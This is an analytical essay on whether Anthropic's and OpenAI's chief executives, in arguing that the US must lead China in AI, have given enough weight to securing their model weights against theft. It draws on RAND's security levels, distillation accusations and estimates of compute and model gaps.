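# AI executives' China-race arguments and the security of their model weights

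## Model weights, security levels and the objection to the race argument

The race argument is the claim that democracies must build advanced AI quickly because China would otherwise lead. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing such a race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Two of the argument's best-known advocates are Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both have argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead.

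Critics object to the race argument on security grounds. A finished AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy. If China can copy the best American models, building them first may be worth little. Critics therefore ask why companies that describe the stakes so gravely have not protected their models accordingly.

### What model weights are

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculations, and the model weights, a very large set of numbers that those calculations use. To set the weights, a training program runs enormous quantities of text through the model, measures the errors and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce them, repeating this until the model performs well.

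A model's weights hold the result of everything its developer spends on data, chips and research. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights pays none of these costs, and the owner still has the original, so nothing is visibly missing.

Unlike most trade secrets, model weights are partly protected by their size. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but the weights of a large model take up terabytes. Copying out two terabytes takes about half an hour at one gigabyte per second and about 23 days at one megabyte per second. Some security specialists therefore want physical caps on how fast data can leave the machines that hold weights. The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful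 and compatible with normal work, while others thought them both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use.

To use stolen weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture and compute (chips and time on them). RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the file anyway. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That figure describes modest use, but a government that wanted the model to serve millions of people or work around the clock on research would need a very large stock of chips. Once the model is running, the thief can use it without restriction, because the company's monitoring and account bans work only on its own servers.

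### What makes up a lead

A lead is the number of months by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a late-2026 podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Such a gap comes from algorithmic secrets, compute and skilled staff as well as weights, and a thief cannot take them all in the same way.

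Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer train better models with the same compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that they are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them, so a company could lose its methods even if its weights were perfectly secure. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalization, or limiting how many people hold a complete insight. At the strictest levels this could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

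Compute is physical hardware, so copying model weights doesn't change how much of it a country has. According to 80,000 Hours, the US has roughly 16 times as much compute as China, and US export controls are meant to preserve that difference by limiting sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. A rival can hire or train skilled staff but can't copy them. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing share of them stay there to work.

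Weight theft by itself therefore transfers only part of the lead, as it stood on the day of the theft. The thief gets the finished model but not the methods for building its successor.

### Theft, distillation and publication

Weight theft means copying a model's weight file without permission, whether by hacking, through an insider or by physical access. Public debate often confuses it with distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation requires access to the service but not to the weights. It is common and often legitimate, since developers distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

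Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of illicitly distilling Claude. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed some 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Anthropic is an interested party, since it sells the service and supports export controls. That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a wider accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six Chinese firms and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

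None of these accusations concerns stolen weights. A distiller only gets an imitation of the model and needs compute to train it, which Anthropic cites as an argument for export controls. Companies stop distillation by spotting suspicious accounts and traffic, but they stop weight theft by controlling networks, buildings and staff. RAND, however, lists distillation among the ways to attack a model's weights, because its study covers imitating a model as well as copying its weights.

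Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download them, run the model privately and modify it. Most leading Chinese companies have done this with their best models, though that may be changing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. The objection to the race argument therefore applies to models whose makers intend to keep the weights to themselves.

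### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) also defines the security scale that most of this debate uses. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights. They sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time and money, and defined a security level (SL) for each class as the protection a system needs against it.

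| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack | Example measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with sensitive access | Copy-resistant software as the only route to the weights; insider-threat program |
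| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Hardware limits on the rate of output; encryption of weights even during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

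Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the four lower levels. A system at one of the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. The line between SL4 and SL5 depends more on how high a priority a state gives an operation than on which state it is. RAND estimates that the top states can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of the SL5 type. The protection a company needs against China therefore depends on how high a priority Beijing puts on getting its models.

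In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the missing measures might take around five years to develop. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. The most controversial measures were those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

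*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of requirements for SL5, the top security level, written for a nonprofit task force. The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. The design keeps weights inside enclaves, each in a single building, on a network with no outside connection, and physically limits how much data can leave an enclave. The acknowledgments list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's chief information security officer, but note that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government involvement.

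### Aschenbrenner's "Lock Down the Labs"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who accepts the race argument, made a well-known early statement of the objection in Situational Awareness, a series of essays he published in June 2024. The series describes artificial general intelligence (AGI, here roughly AI that can do the work of human researchers) as a real possibility within three or four years. One essay, "Lock Down the Labs", claims that the leading American AI companies treat security as an afterthought and are on course to hand their most important work to the Chinese government.

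Aschenbrenner concedes that the theft of GPT-4's weights would have helped China little without the methods behind them. He fears the theft of a later model that can do AI research itself. Even from far behind, China could set copies of that model to work on building better ones, and "any lead the US had would vanish". Such a model also makes it harder to divide a lead into separate parts, since whoever stole it would gain AI researchers and, in time, new algorithmic secrets. He also thinks the size of the lead matters for safety, because one or two years would leave time to make very powerful systems safe and one or two months would not.

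He thinks protecting algorithmic secrets is more urgent than protecting weights, because the companies are already working out the methods that AGI will need. He estimates that stealing these secrets would help China as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. By comparison, he estimates that export controls raise China's compute costs perhaps threefold. He predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest.

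Aschenbrenner comes closest to accusing the leading labs of inconsistency when he describes their "mental dissonance". He writes that they say they will build AGI this decade and that American leadership in it will be decisive for national security, yet when choices become hard, "startup attitudes and commercial interests prevail over the national interest". He does not single out Amodei or Altman. His strongest evidence is Google DeepMind's own safety framework, in which, on his reading, the company places itself at level 0 of a scale that runs to 4. He also cites the indictment of a Google employee who allegedly took AI code, not weights, by pasting it into a notes application and exporting it as PDF files. Much of the rest is hearsay: talk at San Francisco parties, friends' accounts of recruiting offers, and an estimate from a security expert he does not name.

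Situational Awareness also discusses two arguments a company might make against strict security. The first is that it would slow American research too much. Aschenbrenner answers that a 10% slowdown may hurt one company against its American competitors, but that the country does better with 90% of its pace and a secure lead than with full pace and no lead. He expects the government to crack down eventually, and thinks preparing gradually would be less disruptive than a sudden change. The second argument is that the United States could lose its secrets and still stay ahead by moving faster. He doubts this because China may be able to build power plants and data centers more quickly, and he adds that a narrow win would leave no margin for safety.

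### The objection step by step

Put in general form and applied to the two executives, the argument runs as follows.

1. Amodei and Altman justify building fast by the need to lead China.
2. Stolen weights would erase much of that lead.
3. China could steal the weights, given the companies' security.
4. The companies could have protected the weights better, at a cost that a sincere believer in the race would pay.
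5. So the executives' words and their companies' conduct conflict.

Step 1 reports what the executives claim, and the objection does not depend on that claim being true. Some China specialists doubt that there is a race of the kind the executives describe. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Someone who shares these doubts can still raise the objection, and so can Aschenbrenner, who does not share them. As a remedy, Aschenbrenner wants the labs locked down, while a skeptic about the race may want them to slow down.

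The stronger the assumed attacker, the easier it is to believe step 3, that China could steal the weights, and the harder it is to believe step 4, that the company could have prevented the theft at a price it could pay. Step 3 looks strong for a top-priority Chinese operation, but in 2024 RAND regarded the defense needed against one as out of reach, and a company cannot be faulted for failing to do the impossible. A company can clearly afford protection against ordinary criminals and disgruntled employees, but that protection may not stop a state. The objection is strongest between these cases, where an ordinary Chinese state operation could steal the weights and the company could have prevented it.

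Aschenbrenner himself cites an unnamed expert who thought that even an all-out private effort would probably not stop China from stealing the weights if they were its first priority, and that only something close to a government project could reduce the odds of theft to single digits. Aschenbrenner believed in 2024 that China had not yet committed its full espionage effort. He therefore argued that, for the moment, companies only needed to stay ahead of China's current effort and bring in the government as that effort grew.

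## What Amodei and Altman wrote about staying ahead of China

Amodei and Altman have both written that democracies must lead in AI and that China is the main rival. The first step of the objection is that they use the need to lead China to justify building fast. But a country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival down or by stopping its rival from copying what it has built. Altman has mostly argued for building faster, and Amodei for slowing China down.

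Altman and Amodei have not consistently raised the risk of their models being copied. In 2024, Altman listed protection against weight theft first among his requests, but eight months later it was not one of OpenAI's main requests. Amodei raised the security of models with the Senate in 2023, and Anthropic raised it with the White House in March 2025, but he left it out of his best-known essays on China until June 2026.

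### Altman's 2024 op-ed

The *Washington Post* published Altman's "Who will control the future of AI?" on July 25, 2024. He described a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI widely and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench themselves. "There is no third option," he wrote, as quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024). Altman thought the United States was ahead but that its lead was "far from guaranteed", because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up. He cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. He predicted that an authoritarian government with the lead would force companies to share their users' data and would build new tools for spying and cyberattack.

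Altman made four requests, which Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* quotes at length. First, he wanted American companies to develop defenses against hackers "stealing key intellectual property such as model weights and AI training data", and the government to help them do it quickly. Second, he wanted many more data centers and power plants. Third, he wanted a clear policy on export controls and foreign investment, with rules about which chips, training data and code companies may keep in data centers abroad. Fourth, he wanted international norms, perhaps under a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

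In Ma's summary, the security measures are meant to ensure that the American-led coalition keeps its lead. So Altman accepted, at least in outline, that theft could cost the United States its lead. He also gave the first part of the job to companies like his own. But he set no standard or deadline for them, so anyone who says that OpenAI fell short of the op-ed has to supply their own standard. Nor did he suggest that a company should hold back a model until it could protect it. He called the defenses "innovations", which fits RAND's judgment in the same year that nobody could yet build the strongest ones.

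When Axios interviewed Altman about the article, he said that governments were not taking the subject seriously enough, and he asked the states to do more about data centers, power, water and manufacturing. Infrastructure remained his main theme in 2025.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) is mostly about the good that AI could do, but it also proposes an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. To do so, the coalition would secure its supply chain, keep "scaling quickly" (training ever larger models), and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would then use AI to build military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its worst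 adversaries would become isolated and might decide they were better off giving up the competition.

This strategy does not explicitly mention theft. The closest it comes is the phrase about securing the supply chain, which Amodei had earlier defined broadly. In testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on July 25, 2023, he urged Congress to secure the AI supply chain to maintain the US lead and keep the technology from bad actors. He said the chain ran from chip-making equipment through chips to the security of the AI models on the servers of companies like his own. By that definition, the 2024 strategy covers weights, but this isn't clear from the essay alone, because the only resources Amodei names in that passage are chips and semiconductor equipment.

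The MIT physicist Max Tegmark responded sharply to the words "scaling quickly", which he took to mean racing to build artificial general intelligence. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues that if the West follows this strategy, China will too, and both sides will cut corners on safety. He calls the result a suicide race. Unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, he thinks this one would end with everyone losing, because the winner would have built a system that nobody can control. He also says that other industries have invented arguments against regulation to protect their profits, though he leaves open whether Amodei's argument is one of them.

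Tegmark would oppose the strategy even if nobody could ever copy a weight file. The security objection is narrower. People who agree that democracies should lead can still raise it, because it is about whether the strategy leaves out something it needs to work.

### The case for chip controls

Amodei argued for export controls twice in January 2025, first in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed on January 6, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). He wrote it with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. They predicted that by 2027 AI from the leading companies would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They warned that if the United States failed to lead, another country, "most likely China", could overtake it economically and militarily. They thought the next four years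 would matter for decades, because gains in AI would build on one another.

Most of Amodei and Pottinger's proposals concerned chips. They wrote that China was getting around the export controls by using shell companies to set up data centers in countries that could still import American chips. They proposed that such countries should get the chips only if their data centers met verifiable security standards and promised not to help Chinese AI. They also wanted the government to track exports of AI hardware, and the largest data centers to be kept in the United States and its closest partners. They welcomed Trump's promise to speed up data center construction at home and asked him to use AI more within government.

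Amodei and Pottinger proposed the security standards for those foreign data centers to stop China from evading chip controls. The standards might also have protected any weights stored there. But they did not mention weights or theft, or ask American AI companies to do anything to secure their own systems.

Amodei's second piece, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", came later the same month. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at lower cost. Amodei argued that export controls now mattered more, although some people had concluded from the release that the controls had failed. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, both it and the United States would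 have such systems. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while, and their advantage might then last because AI can help build better AI.

In one of his plainest statements of the race argument, Amodei wrote that companies in the US and other democracies "must have better models than those in China ...". He did not present export controls as a substitute for competing.

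Theft matters most to the argument of this second essay. Amodei reasons that China will not have the most powerful models if it lacks enough chips, but that is true only if China has to train them itself. He could reply that a chip shortage would still keep China from using a stolen model on a large scale. That would be a serious reply, but he did not discuss theft in the essay. In a footnote, he also declined to take a position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models.

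### What the companies asked Washington for in 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for suggestions for an AI Action Plan, and Anthropic and OpenAI both replied in March. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and government testing of models for national security risks. It made separate requests about the security of AI companies, asking for faster security clearances for their staff, new security standards for AI infrastructure, and channels, some of them classified, through which intelligence agencies could warn the companies about threats. Its other requests included 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and wider use of AI in government.

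Amodei's writing about China generally doesn't discuss weight security, but Anthropic's submission to the White House is an important exception. It asked for help with weight security two months after he published an op-ed that left the subject out. However, the submission came from the company and reached far fewer readers than his essays did.

OpenAI made a stronger case for speed. Its March 13 submission warned that the American lead was not wide and was narrowing, citing DeepSeek as evidence. The company asked for federal rules that would override state AI laws, and for voluntary cooperation between companies and the government. It also wanted an export policy that would spread American AI abroad, legal freedom to train models on copyrighted material, more infrastructure, and more use of AI in government. If Chinese developers could train on any data and American developers could not,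 it wrote, the race was effectively over. Protecting weights, which Altman had put first eight months earlier, was not one of its headline requests.

Altman made a similar argument on May 8, 2025, when he testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about winning the AI race. He said it was hard to say how far ahead of China the United States was, but that the gap was not a huge amount of time. He concentrated on infrastructure and light federal rules. He said that requiring government approval before the release of a powerful model would be disastrous for American leadership. Of everything either man said in 2024 and 2025, this comes closest to the first step of the objection in its simple form, that China is the reason not to slow down.

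Anthropic continued to emphasize chips for the rest of the year. In December, Tarun Chhabra, who leads the company's national security policy, told a Senate Foreign Relations panel that the point he most wanted senators to remember was about access to advanced chips. Chhabra (2025) also faulted the Biden administration for not acting quickly or decisively enough to extend the American lead.

### Amodei's buffer

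Amodei's longest statement of his views is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay published on January 26, 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed that morning. The essay describes five kinds of risk from AI and possible responses to each. One risk is that someone could use AI to seize power, and Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first among the actors he worries about. He writes that China is second only to the United States in AI and has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He adds that he bears the Chinese people no ill will and that they are the most likely victims.

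Amodei's first remedy is to sell China no chips, chip-making tools or data centers. He thinks this may be the single most important thing democracies can do, because China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips and he expects the decisive period to fall within those years. He compares selling China the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

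Amodei calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company stopped, others would build the same systems nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, the authoritarian countries would carry on. But he thinks the democracies can slow down slightly if they deny China chips for a few years. That would give them a "buffer" they can use to build powerful AI more carefully while still going fast enough "to comfortably beat the autocracies". He doubts that the buffer can last more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

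Amodei's argument is more careful than the one critics usually attribute to him. China is his reason for not stopping, and he sees chip controls as a way to make it possible to slow down a little. But his argument depends on weight security at least as much as a plain call for speed does, because a company that uses part of its lead for caution has a smaller lead left. If China copied an American model while the democracies were using their buffer to test it, the theft would shrink the buffer, though China would still be short of chips to run the copy.

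Amodei says nothing about this in the essay or its 46 footnotes. Other parts of the essay make the omission more surprising. He thinks AI may be only one or two years from building its own successors, and says democracies must make sure an authoritarian country does not reach that point first. He notes that hackers are already using AI for state-sponsored espionage. He also believes sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, which would presumably include those that hold an AI company's weights.

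Amodei comes closest to discussing theft of model weights when he worries that a non-democratic government could seize large data centers on its soil and use the AI running inside for its own purposes. He ranks this danger well below the danger from China, which develops AI itself. Elsewhere he mentions the safeguards that Anthropic adopted for its more capable models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, but he describes only the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, not the standard for protecting weights that is part of the same tier. He also suggests promises that AI companies might make to the public, such as not stockpiling military hardware, but protecting their weights isn't one of them.

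### Anthropic's plan for 2028

Four months later, on May 14, Anthropic published the policy paper *2028* (2026), which describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In the one the company wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and in the other, the two countries are nearly level. The company estimated that the American lead was several months or more when the paper was written, but called such estimates uncertain.

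Anthropic gives the usual reasons for wanting the lead, such as military power and the leading country's influence over the rules for AI. It also argues on safety grounds that in a close race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Tegmark gave the same warning in 2024 and concluded that democracies should not race, but the company concludes that they should get far enough ahead that nobody has to race. Anthropic uses the word "race" but warns that it can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good.

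Anthropic thinks that Chinese companies have stayed close through illicit access to compute, using smuggled chips and data centers abroad, and to American models. It therefore asks the government to close the loopholes in chip controls, restrict access to American models and deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI.

Anthropic uses the phrase "illicit access to models" for distillation and for Chinese companies' use of American models in their own research, and none of its three requests concerns weight theft. It seems to take Chinese hackers seriously, since it writes in the same paper that the CCP already hacks large corporations and government agencies. Yet in its hopeful scenario, a model that an American company releases in 2028 gives the United States capabilities that China will not have until 2029 or 2030. The United States would have that lead only if China had to build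 its own equivalent rather than steal the weights.

The hopeful scenario does include better protection for American secrets, but as a benefit of the lead. The companies would first have to keep that lead until 2028. American defenders then use their superior AI to find weaknesses and push Chinese hackers out of their systems. Anthropic had some evidence that AI could help defenders. It reports that Firefox's makers, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

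### Weight security as a public-safety rule

In June 2026 Amodei made weight security one of his own policy proposals. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results are no longer enough, and that the government should regulate the most advanced AI somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check each powerful model for four kinds of danger: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Separately, AI companies would have to meet strong security standards that protect their weights, undergo regular tests by friendly attackers, and cooperate with the government against "major threat actors".

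He makes this proposal in the essay's first part, on regulation and public safety. In the fifth part, on keeping democracies in the lead, he returns to chips. He compares a country whose rival is three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants a global coalition of democracies that shares chips and chip-making equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries, and he asks Congress for tighter controls. He doesn't discuss in that part the possible theft of models trained on the coalition's chips.

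Amodei does write that the coalition should carry the ideas of the first four parts into international policy, and weight security is one of those ideas, so a generous reader could count it as part of his geopolitical plan. But his own list of what the coalition should do covers the supply chain, mutual defense, the sharing of benefits, and risks such as biological weapons and cyberattack.

The placement matters because the two arguments justify different amounts of security. If weight security is a matter of public safety, the risk is that terrorists or criminals might get a model with its safeguards removed, and protection against moderately skilled thieves addresses much of that risk. Preserving a lead over China requires far stronger protection, because the weights have to be secure against theft by a state. Amodei's phrase about major threat actors suggests that he had states in mind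 as well, but he does not say how strong the standards should be.

### Speed, chips and theft compared

The texts up to June 2026 compare as follows.

| Date | Text | Claim about China | Main requests | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei, Senate testimony | The US should keep its lead | Secure the AI supply chain; test models | Yes, as model security |
| July 2024 | Altman, *Washington Post* op-ed | Authoritarian states may overtake the US | Security, infrastructure, export policy, global norms | Yes, the first request |
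| October 2024 | Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace" | Democracies need a clear advantage over adversaries | Secure the supply chain, scale quickly, deny chips | Not by name |
| January 2025 | Amodei and Pottinger, *Wall Street Journal* op-ed | China could surpass the US economically and militarily | Chip controls; faster data center building | No |
| January 2025 | Amodei, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" | Without enough chips, China will lack the most powerful AI | Chip controls | No |
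| March 2025 | Anthropic, AI Action Plan submission | The US must keep its lead | Model testing, chip controls, lab security, energy | Yes, as lab security |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, AI Action Plan submission | The American lead is narrow and shrinking | Override state laws, allow training on copyrighted work, build infrastructure | Not a headline request |
| May 2025 | Altman, Senate testimony | The US is not far ahead | Infrastructure; light federal rules | Not a main point |
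| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | The CCP is the gravest threat of AI-enabled tyranny | Sell China no chips, tools or data centers | No |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, *2028* | China is close behind through loopholes and distillation | Chip controls, action on distillation, AI exports | No |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Falling years behind in AI would be a military disaster | Mandatory testing, weight security, chip controls | Yes, under public safety |

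The first step of the objection fits Altman and OpenAI well in 2025, when they cited the narrowness of the American lead to argue against rules that would slow them down. It fits Amodei only partly. He wrote of "scaling quickly" in 2024 and of the need for better models than China's in January 2025, but he mostly asks the government to slow China down. By June 2026 he was also proposing that the government should be able to stop any company's release, including his own company's. His view, fairly stated, is that democracies can't stop while China continues. The objection applies to that view too, because if China could copy the weights, the democracies' lead would shrink whether they had used it to go faster or to be more careful.

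The gaps in Amodei's essays have more than one possible explanation. Only the government can control chip exports, so an article addressed to the government would naturally focus on them, while a company can start to protect its own weights without asking anyone. This is a good defense of the op-ed with Pottinger, but a weaker one of *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei had 38 pages and wrote at length about what AI companies should do themselves. A less charitable explanation is that chip makers bear most of the direct costs of chip controls, whereas Anthropic would bear those of strong weight security. However, Anthropic's submission of March 2025 and Amodei's essay of June 2026 both asked for standards that Anthropic itself would have to meet, which counts against that explanation. Amodei also writes that many people had urged the company to stop advocating policies that the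 government opposed, including export controls, because the advocacy might hurt the company.

Both men changed their emphasis again in September 2026. On September 12 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Eight months earlier, Amodei had said he was skeptical of most kinds of international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception. Altman's position had changed even more. In May 2025 he had told the Senate that waiting for government approval would make the country lose its lead.

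## How much of a lead stolen weights would erase

The second step of the objection is that stolen weights would erase much of the American lead. A theft would close the gap in models as soon as the copy worked, but it would leave the gap in compute, which people who doubt this step think matters more.

### How far ahead the United States is

Other estimates of the gap in models are close to the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours gives. Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter and podcast, put it at five or six months in about July 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. He said the gap had been nine to 12 months two months earlier and about 18 months when ChatGPT came out. An estimate that can halve in two months depends heavily on which models companies have just released, so none of these figures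 is accurate to the month.

Estimates of the gap in compute are steadier. Schneider's team calculates that the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much compute as China. He expects a similar ratio for the next five years, which analysts can forecast by counting chip factories and the machines inside them. Anthropic cites a forecast that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens export controls. It also cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

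Government policy could change these ratios quickly. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Washington also let Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China, about twice as much.

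| Source | Date | Gap between best models | Compute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 2025 | One to two years, inferred from compute | About 10 to 1, US to China |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | At least several months | About 11 to 1, US to China, with tighter controls |
| Schneider, on CFR's podcast | About July 2026 | Five or six months | 10 or 12 to 1, rest of the world to China |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Six and a half months | About 16 to 1, US to China |

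The first row, Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb that ten times the compute is worth one to two years, implies a longer lead than the later estimates, which put China only about half a year behind. If the rule is roughly right, Chinese companies have already closed half or more of the gap that their chip shortage should have caused. They could have done so through smuggled chips, data centers abroad, published research and distillation. Stealing the weights of a released model would close only the remaining half year.

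### Why a thief would still need chips

Schneider makes the case for compute most directly. He thinks the two countries' methods and data will even out over time, partly because "you can steal weights", and that how much AI a country can run will matter most in the long run. He also says that serving a model to many users takes far more compute than training it. If so, stealing weights saves a country only the smaller amount of compute. A country with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many copies of the same model, so it can automate much less of its economy.

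A stolen model also falls behind once its owner builds a better one. To keep up, the thief must steal again or do its own research, and research needs compute too. Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, so a developer with more chips finds more improvements. It made this argument in response to the worry that export controls would push Chinese researchers to invent more efficient methods, but the argument applies equally to a thief trying to improve on stolen weights.

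This reply has several gaps. Some dangerous uses of AI don't need many copies of a model. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the CCP would have had first access to a system that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. It adds that a government can field a new military capability within weeks. A country that stole such a model would get the same benefits, and could search a great deal of software for vulnerabilities even with a tenth of America's chips.

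National totals can also overstate the American lead, because American compute is divided among competing companies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional future in which American companies hold 70% of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and China holds 10%. But the leading American company has only 20%, while nearly all of China's compute serves a single national project. That company therefore has only about twice as much compute as the Chinese project, although American companies together have seven times as much as China.

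A thief could also get more use from its chips by distilling the stolen model into a smaller one, as developers do with their own models. It could run the stolen weights in Southeast Asia too, where Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Anthropic. The companies can do this because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. A thief doing the same would risk exposing the theft to the data center's owners.

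China's shortage of compute is therefore a strong reason to doubt that stealing weights would give it the economic benefits of leading in AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the theft would help much with hacking or weapons research.

### A worked example

The harm a theft does to the owner also depends on how quickly the owner pulls ahead again. Suppose, for illustration, that the American lead is seven months, a theft cuts it to zero, and China then progresses at 70% of the American speed. The gap would reopen by 0.3 months each month, so regaining a seven-month lead would take 7 ÷ 0.3, or about 23 months.

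After 23 months, the company is seven months ahead again. Without the theft, it would have been about 14 months ahead, because a rival moving at 70% of its speed would have kept falling further behind. If neither speed changes, a single theft leaves the lead seven months shorter at every later date.

Now suppose China steals the latest weights every six months. The gap grows to 1.8 months, falls to zero with the next theft and starts growing again, so it averages 0.9 months. The American company does all the work of advancing the frontier, but it is never two months ahead. The results change a lot with the thief's speed:

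| Thief's speed, as a share of the owner's | Gap reopens each month by | Time to regain seven months | Largest gap with a theft every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 months | 14 months | 3.0 months |
| 70% | 0.3 months | 23 months | 1.8 months |
| 90% | 0.1 months | 70 months | 0.6 months |

The example assumes that a stolen model works at once, which favors China. If China needed two months to get each copy running well, it would start two months behind after every theft. At 70% speed, the gap would range from 2.0 to 3.8 months.

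Nobody knows which speed is realistic. If China has gone from 18 months behind to six since late 2022, as Schneider's rough figures suggest, it has been moving faster than the United States. But that pace probably overstates how fast it would move after a theft. A country that is behind can copy what the leader has already shown to work. If stolen weights brought China level, it would have less left to copy, and its own research and its shortage of chips would matter more.

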